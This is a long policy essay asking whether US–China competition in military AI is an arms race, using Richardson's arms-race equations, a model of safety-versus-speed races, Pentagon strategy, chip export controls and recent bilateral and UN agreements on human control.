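A's stock of arms is x and B's is y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those stocks change. The number a measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and b measures how strongly B reacts to A's. Richardson called m and n "fatigue", because the cost of the arms a country already has slows further buying. He called g and h "grievance", meaning any reason to arm that would remain if the other side had no weapons.

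The stocks settle at a stable level only if mn is greater than ab. Suppose a = b = 0.8 and m = n = 1, and A adds one unit. B eventually adds 0.8 of a unit in reply, then A adds 0.64 and B adds 0.51, so the replies shrink toward zero. If each reply were as large as the one before, the stocks would keep growing.

Let g = h = 1. If both sides see each other accurately, they settle at 5 units each, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. If each side overestimates the other's stock by 20 percent, its reaction to the real stock rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and they settle at 25 units each. With a 25 percent overestimate, the reaction reaches 1, so each side always wants one unit more than the other has, and no stable level exists.

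| What the two sides believe | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 5 | 5 |
| Both estimates are one unit too high | 9 | 9 |
| Both estimates are 20% too high | 25 | 25 |
| Both estimates are 25% too high | No stable level | No stable level |
| Only A's estimate is 20% too high | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Only A's estimate is 20% too low | 3.4 | 3.7 |

A constant error of one unit leads to 9 and a constant error of 20 percent leads to 25, even though one unit is 20 percent of the original 5, because the percentage error grows with the rival's real stock. An analyst who once counted the same launcher twice makes a one-unit error, while one who assumes that the enemy always hides a fifth more than the photographs show makes a 20 percent error.

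When only A overestimates, B ends up with 55 percent more arms than before, although B misjudged nothing. A ends up 9 percent ahead of B, and would have ended up 9 percent behind if it had underestimated B by 20 percent. A planner who cares mainly about not being behind therefore has a reason to overestimate the rival, even though both countries then spend more on arms.

It is also hard to tell early on where such a contest is going. If the time unit is a year and both sides start at 5, they reach 5.8 after one year with an overestimate of 20 percent and 6.0 with an overestimate of 25 percent.

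These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured a or b for military AI, and there is no agreed unit for x or y. x and y could stand for users, processors, trained staff or targets found per hour, and each choice would describe a different race. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that someone who picks the right statistics can tell almost any story about who is ahead.

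The model has a weak record even for ordinary weapons. Richardson described its equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He found support for them in the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, but Smith reports limited evidence for stable equations of this kind since then. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 until about 1997. Two countries' spending can also rise together because both fear a third, or because each has a powerful arms industry at home.

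### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.

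If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster when each of two teams makes its best choice given what the other is doing. The figures are calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

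| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger because the teams can see when a contest is close. Suppose two bitter rivals know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the other team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.3. The other team would take that gamble because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can only rule this out by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Even with no precautions, the other team could then only draw level. The leader wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If its lead had been 1 or more, it could have won with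 complete safety.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak. But the stronger team wins in this model, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. In the second row of the table, that happens often enough to make private knowledge more dangerous than public knowledge. More information is therefore not always more dangerous, although knowing neither team's capability is the safest of the three conditions.

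Armstrong and colleagues assume that what the teams know is true, but a false belief could do the same harm. In their model, the dangerous mistake is for a leader to believe its rival is closer behind than it really is. If a leader had a lead of 0.6 but believed it was only 0.2, it would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would double from 40 to 80 percent.

The result also requires that there is a single winner, that each team decides only once, and that the teams cannot make an agreement. Most importantly, a disaster must harm every team equally, an assumption that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out. Military targeting is different, because when software helps misidentify a school, the victims usually live in the other country. A military that skimps on testing therefore has less to lose than the teams in the model.

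Secrecy looks much less attractive when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot properly observe whether their rivals have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. So it may be safer for rivals not to know exactly how close they are, but if they have agreed to slow down, they need to be able to check on each other.

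In the 2013 model, when both teams' capabilities are known, the team that is behind gives up and safety depends on the leader's precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead links people's unsafe choices to being behind, as well as to the opponent's behaviour and the first round's result. The researchers found these patterns by exploring their data rather than testing preregistered predictions, and the players risked only their own losses. Still, the finding fits a worry Scharre expressed in December 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast. He thought the PLA might take more risks with testing than the US military because it feels behind.

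### Why software makes the problem harder

Missiles fit Richardson's equations fairly well, because a satellite can count launchers. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can do this for a targeting program. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), thinks misperceptions of technological progress could be especially insidious for AI.

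Military AI makes the security dilemma worse because a rival cannot easily tell whether it is meant for defence or attack. Suppose US staff prepare software to find and rank the ships of a fleet invading Taiwan. Given different data, the same program could rank Chinese airfields for a surprise attack. China cannot see which data the staff have loaded, and even if it could, the staff might load different data the next day. By contrast, a minefield off a beach is much easier to recognise as defensive.

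Software also spreads more quickly than most weapons. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. OpenAI had revealed little about its method, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Richardson's terms, A's progress can therefore increase B's stock without B deciding to spend more.

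The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades, and these depend on factories, capital and skills that a rival can't get by copying files. Military AI is partly protected in the same way, because a rival that copies a model still needs processors to run it, data from its own sensors and officers who know how to use the results.

Private companies pay for most AI research, which weakens the fatigue term in Richardson's equations, the term for how the burden of arms spending slows a buildup. A government must pay the full cost of each battleship it builds, but it can license an AI model that commercial customers have largely paid for. Companies also release models for reasons unrelated to war, but a rival's intelligence service may count each release as a military advance.

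Pressure on a military can affect how it tests equipment as well as what it buys. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. The effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so skipped tests do not prove that a country is racing. But the case shows that deadlines can lead to fatal shortcuts, and fear of a rival can create such deadlines.

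The danger may be greatest when a capability is new, because each side then has the strongest reason to hurry and the least experience of how the system fails. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes an earlier study's warning that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes something possible, such as tracking a target that could previously hide.

Rivals can also compete to make decisions faster, which might hardly change their military spending. Suppose A needs 60 minutes to examine and approve a target, and each side in turn tries to take 20 percent less time than the other. B cuts its time to 48 minutes, then A cuts to 38 and B to 31. After ten such steps, one side takes 8 minutes and the other 6.4. Neither has gained much over the other, but both have lost most of the time they had to notice a mistake.

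Stock markets had a similar problem when computers began trading in milliseconds, and sudden crashes followed. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices moved too fast. As Scharre notes, no regulator can impose such a halt on two armies.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race, relying on a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries with roughly comparable strength and closely linked defence policies must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than pressure from inside each country. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25.

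The United States and China arguably meet the first part of this definition. But Bloomberg Government estimated US military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent, citing a Bloomberg count that was already a couple of years old. He called the situation "clearly not an arms race" and preferred the term "adoption competition", because both countries have access to similar technology and the hard part is using it well.

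Scharre's evidence is weaker than it looks, because his figures show AI's share of spending and Wallace's test concerns growth in total spending. If AI spending is 1 percent of a budget and grows by 50 percent a year, it adds only half a percentage point to the growth of the total. Wallace's test was designed for battleships and could miss an intense competition in cheap software. Scharre partly allows for this. He thinks that a competition in speed could resemble what biologists call an arms race, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gets ahead.

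He also said in the interview that the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. Within three months, US forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. The estimate may still hold for much of the force, but the delay was far shorter for language models.

Other critics object to the term because of its effects. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both a real race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can start one by creating a security dilemma, in which each new round of investment seems to confirm that the race was already real. They also object that a race has a finish line, whereas neither country can win this competition permanently without conquering or disabling the other.

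The effect of the word "race" is hard to separate from the effect of the weapons, since Chinese planners would react to Maven whatever Americans called it. But Defense Secretary Hegseth has connected the two himself. He predicted that military AI would be a race, and Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The case for competing anyway starts with deterrence. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that making a rival less secure can be useful if it makes the rival less willing to attack. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to have "robust military superiority", a phrase that *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* cites and disputes. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania collection, Kreps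 argues that accelerating could help strategic stability. Her argument is about AI that could match people at most kinds of work, so it does not directly apply to software that ranks targets.

Supporters of this view also fear that A risks defeat if it slows down without verifying that B has done the same. If B has secretly kept going, A may not find out until they are at war. Robert Work, the official who founded Project Maven, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

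A lead can deter a rival only if the rival can see it. A missile test could impress the Soviet Union, but a secret improvement in target recognition has no deterrent effect. Demonstrating the improvement may deter the rival, but it also reveals what works and gives the rival a reason to catch up. A lead in processors or trained crews is easier to demonstrate and harder to copy, so the argument that a lead deters is stronger for those than for a model.

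A military that can't verify whether its rivals are holding back has good reason not to give up useful software alone. That uncertainty is a poor reason to skip tests, though, because a military can test its own systems without anyone else's agreement, and a system that works is more useful in a war than one that doesn't. The decision is harder when testing takes six months and commanders expect a war in three, because an untested program might save lives or it might flag the wrong trucks.

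### How to tell a race from modernisation

The table lists observations that would help distinguish an arms race from ordinary modernisation, and the public evidence available by November 2026.

| What to observe | In an arms race | In ordinary modernisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total military spending | Grows by more than 10% a year on both sides | Grows by about 4–5% | China's announced budget grew by roughly 6% a year over a decade |
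| Military use of AI | Both sides speed up in response to each other | Each follows its own schedule | Maven grew from more than 20,000 users to more than 100,000 in 16 months; no comparable Chinese figures |
| Timing | Purchases follow the rival's moves | Purchases follow new products, budgets and other wars | Many PLA requests concern US ships and submarines; Maven's growth coincided with a war against Iran |
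| Testing | Officials shorten it and give the rival as the reason | Standards stay the same, or change for other reasons | Hegseth halved the Pentagon's testing office, but called its work redundant |

China's announced budget does not meet Wallace's test, though it may leave out some military spending. Nobody can properly apply the test to AI spending alone, because the two American shares are too old to describe 2026, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the Pentagon had no good answer to how much it spends on AI.

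The user counts for Maven are more recent, but new software often grows quickly from a small base, and Maven would probably have gained users during the Iran war even if China had no military AI. The PLA's requests are better evidence of rivalry because they name the kinds of targets US forces would present, but they don't show that the PLA bought more in response to any recent US action.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the largest technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If the Pentagon buys more AI because of this lobbying, its spending may look like a reaction to China even though the cause is domestic. Wallace would not count that as an arms race, but a Chinese planner who saw only the purchases might respond as if it were one.

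The evidence supports rivalry and rapid American adoption, but it does not yet show that each side is reacting to the other, which is what defines an arms race. A sharper test would come if US intelligence concluded that the PLA had far fewer working systems than it had thought. If the Pentagon then slowed its own purchases, the earlier estimate had probably been driving them. The missile gap suggests that purchases might not slow. After learning that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

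## How the claim is used in policy, and what has been tried to slow the race

The United States deployed its Minuteman missiles even after the missile gap proved false, so it must have had other reasons for building them. Likewise, if an AI policy would make sense even against a slower rival, its justification does not depend on the claim that the rival is speeding up.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

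In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the US military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI. He used the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race", but in the unclassified text he named no adversary and gave no estimate of any rival's progress. He also wrote that innovation at American companies was fuelling the race. If he is right, the race would continue even if China stopped.

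Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to show its first results to users. Swarm Forge looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops agents for decisions ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in "hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mainly for office work. Hegseth mentioned adversaries only when describing Ender's Foundry, a simulation project.

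The table applies the check to five of his other orders.

| Order | Deadline | Would it make sense if rivals were slower? |
|---|---|---|
| Give troops the newest commercial models | 30 days after public release | Yes, but 60 or 90 days would often be soon enough |
| List the Pentagon's data and share it more widely | 30 days for the lists; seven days to justify a refusal | Yes; the analyst's note about the Minab school was in a separate system |
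| Put "any lawful use" in AI contracts | 180 days | Yes; the argument that elected officials should decide needs no rival |
| Create a board that can waive rules not set by law | Meets monthly | Yes for pointless rules, much less for safety tests |
| Review funding for exercises that make little use of AI | None | Less; troops also need to practise for when the software fails |

Hegseth's order to create a "Barrier Removal Board" depends more than his other orders on the claim that rivals are racing ahead. He listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers", along with slow hiring. The board could apparently waive parts of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, because the directive is a policy rather than a law. It cannot waive the binding provisions of the 2026 defence act, which *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses alongside the memorandum's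 demand for speed. Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly each project deploys its software. He asked for measures of use and "mission impact", but not for any specifically of errors.

The 30-day limit for new models allows testing, but it favours automated tests over slower ones that involve officers.

Hegseth's claim of a lead could also support more caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. His best reply would be that software leads are short, since DeepSeek needed only four months to release a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. The war with Iran, which began seven weeks after he signed the memorandum, also gave commanders a more immediate reason to hurry.

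The Pentagon justifies some of its AI projects without pointing to a rival. In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools that help staff classify and declassify documents. He blamed outdated procedures, and the Air Force had reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Budgets and chips

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. Deterring China was one of the stated aims of the budget as a whole, but cheap drones had already transformed the war in Ukraine, and that alone would justify a large programme. The claim about China matters more for what the Pentagon buys than for whether it has a large programme, because drones that have to cross the Pacific need much more range than those used at the front in Ukraine.

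Export controls depend on a different version of the claim, about what China could do with more advanced chips. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of these chips to China in 2022, it argued that they could speed up Chinese military decisions and improve autonomous weapons. The controls could therefore make sense even if the PLA had fielded very little AI. They make most sense if a lack of chips is holding China back and it cannot soon make its own.

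On 16 November 2026 the department extended the controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures.

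Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", which supports the export controls. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argue that restrictions only push China to build its own industry. Trump has partly agreed, acknowledging that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

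Trump's government still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he has also suggested China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. These decisions fit a policy of selling to China while staying a generation ahead better than they fit the belief that Chinese military AI is an emergency.

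### Regulation and the laboratories' reasons

Trump also uses the race to argue against strict regulation. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen he said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. He said he would accept "reasonable" rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

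The economic objection does not depend on China. The objection about leadership depends on how much a rule would slow American companies compared with the size of their lead, which Trump describes as "a lot". If the lead is seven months, Epoch's average, and a new testing rule delays every American release by one month, the lead falls to six months and stays there, because the delay does not grow from one model to the next. A rule that slowed the research itself would reduce the lead more, since the loss would grow every year.

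Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. That claim is too sweeping, since the hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, an American model. Better American models may help defenders, but attackers can use them too.

AI laboratories have used the rivalry to explain their military work. When Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In December 2024, OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril cited an accelerating race with China when they announced a partnership on defences against drones. That work would have made sense without a race with China, because a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia had killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024.

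Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants AI to help democracies defeat autocratic rivals. In one statement, he gave this as a reason for supplying the Pentagon and refused to drop his company's two restrictions. Believing in the rivalry therefore doesn't determine which limits a supplier should accept.

### The same argument in Beijing

In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government used its complaints about the United States to justify putting more effort into modernising the PLA. It described the growing military use of AI, warned of technological surprise and a widening gap between generations of weapons, and admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

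Most of that policy would probably have followed even if American AI had been less advanced. The paper also cites Taiwan and territorial disputes, and it sets long-term goals for 2035 and mid-century. American progress better explains the programme's emphasis on AI than the programme as a whole.

Hegseth said the United States was ahead and Beijing said China was behind, but both concluded that their own country should speed up. If each government would speed up whether it was ahead or behind, better intelligence about who is ahead would not slow either of them.

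### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Like the earlier national pledges, the affirmation covered only the final decision.

The United States and China had held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to start a new dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). At a September summit in Washington they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and the White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November. It is not clear which incidents would call for a warning (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is also unclear who would staff the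 channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping them subject to human judgment. Trump and Xi met nine days later, but it is unclear whether any session of the dialogue has taken place.

The day after the summit, Bessent announced a broader understanding about military AI. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement. In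 the Chinese account, Xi said AI must always remain under human control but did not specifically mention military decisions (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

The two halves of Bessent's statement lead to different rules. If people must be involved in every military decision, a drone that chooses its own target may break the agreement. If the limit applies only to major actions, the drone is probably allowed. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has defined a major action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The American campaign against Iran would comply on either reading if an officer approved each strike, even after only a few seconds' review.

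Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The false report about the Chinese ship is one such scenario, and the two governments could use it to test their new channel. Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a boarding that never happened, and telling Beijing would reveal that Washington had been reading messages about the ship.

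The choice of negotiators may also limit what the talks can achieve. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade teams now do most of the coordination, and the talks are likely to lean towards export controls. These teams meet often, so the dialogue is less likely to lapse. But trade officials do not run targeting systems, and either side could suspend the safety talks over a dispute about chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

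### Wider agreements, and the gap around decision support

The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, promising legal reviews, testing, training and oversight by senior officials. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined. The final version dropped an early draft's call for human control over nuclear decisions.

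A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost the support of the two main rivals, the United States and China. China endorsed the first summit's statement in 2023, and the United States endorsed those of 2023 and 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding list of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

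The United Nations talks could still lead to a treaty, but only on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. Government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The experts' previous task was only to draft elements of an instrument, so this is progress, though slow. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

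About 100 countries at the conference supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty without those three might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

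| Agreement or process | What it asks governments to do | Binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Keep people in control of nuclear use | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Meet, and warn each other of serious AI incidents | No | Only if its failures count as incidents |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Involve people in military decisions | No; unwritten | Yes, but with no standard of review |
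| Political declaration, 2023 | Review, test and oversee military AI | No | Yes |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | Keep people responsible, test systems, train users | No | Yes |
| UN talks, to 2028 | Draft an instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No |

Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the false report about the ship. It probably would not have prevented the strike on the Minab school either, since nothing made public suggests that software launched that attack by itself. Decision support is harder to include in a treaty because the same program may summarise both travel rules and intelligence. Armies also have less reason to give it up, because they already use it every day.

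### Why software is hard to verify

Software has no equivalent of the neutron measurements that identified banned Soviet missiles. Researchers are developing methods that examine a model's internal calculations to work out how it reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

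Suppose two countries agree that an officer must spend at least two minutes on each target. An inspector visits a headquarters and finds a timer that prevents faster approvals. The next day, an administrator turns it off. Computer logs would record the change, but the host controls the logs and could show the inspector a false copy. To rule that out, the inspector would need access to the live system, which would also reveal the targets and the intelligence behind them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this conflict between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is rare in general.

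Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for agreed limits on military AI. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Some propose a harder approach, in which rivals would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. This approach depends on the same uncertain estimates of a rival's progress, and a wrong estimate could lead to an attack.

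### Measures that need less trust

Incident notification is the most developed proposal, because the United States and China already have a channel for it. Its precedents include US–Soviet agreements on nuclear accidents in 1971 and dangerous encounters at sea in 1972. Notification can be useful even without inspections. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have seen the boarding but not the chatbot's mistake, and a quick explanation might have kept it from assuming a deliberate provocation.

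One objection is that a government could blame a deliberate attack on software. Even a true explanation may not be believed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had misidentified the building and its databases did not show the embassy's current address, but China did not accept the explanation. If governments agreed beforehand on what evidence to provide, such as the time of an order and the source of the error, an honest account would be easier to believe.

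Agreed tests could start with the methods that Bessent wants to exchange. Each military could, for example, check whether its software detects that a building on an old target list is now a school. Neither could be sure that the other had tested the version it uses, but a country that adopts a better test benefits even if its rival cheats. Publishing the results would show an enemy how to fool the software, but the militaries could share the method and keep the results secret.

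The proposal most like counting missiles is to monitor computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check what a developer had trained. This could help verify a limit on very large training runs, but not a limit on how armies use the finished models. A headquarters can run an open-weight model on far fewer chips, and a drone's vision model needs only a small computer. China might also regard the monitoring as another export control, particularly if American companies designed the chips and the monitoring software.

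Excluding specific uses would require less technology. Governments could readily rule out AI control of nuclear launch, for example, because they already want a person to decide. Outsiders could not easily verify the promise, but neither side would gain much by breaking it. A more useful exclusion would also cover advice, by forbidding staff to pass an AI-written warning of a nuclear attack to a leader until a person had checked it against the original sensor data. The objection is that a missile may arrive within half an hour, which leaves little time for checking. But the same time pressure also makes it harder for the leader to discover that a warning is false.
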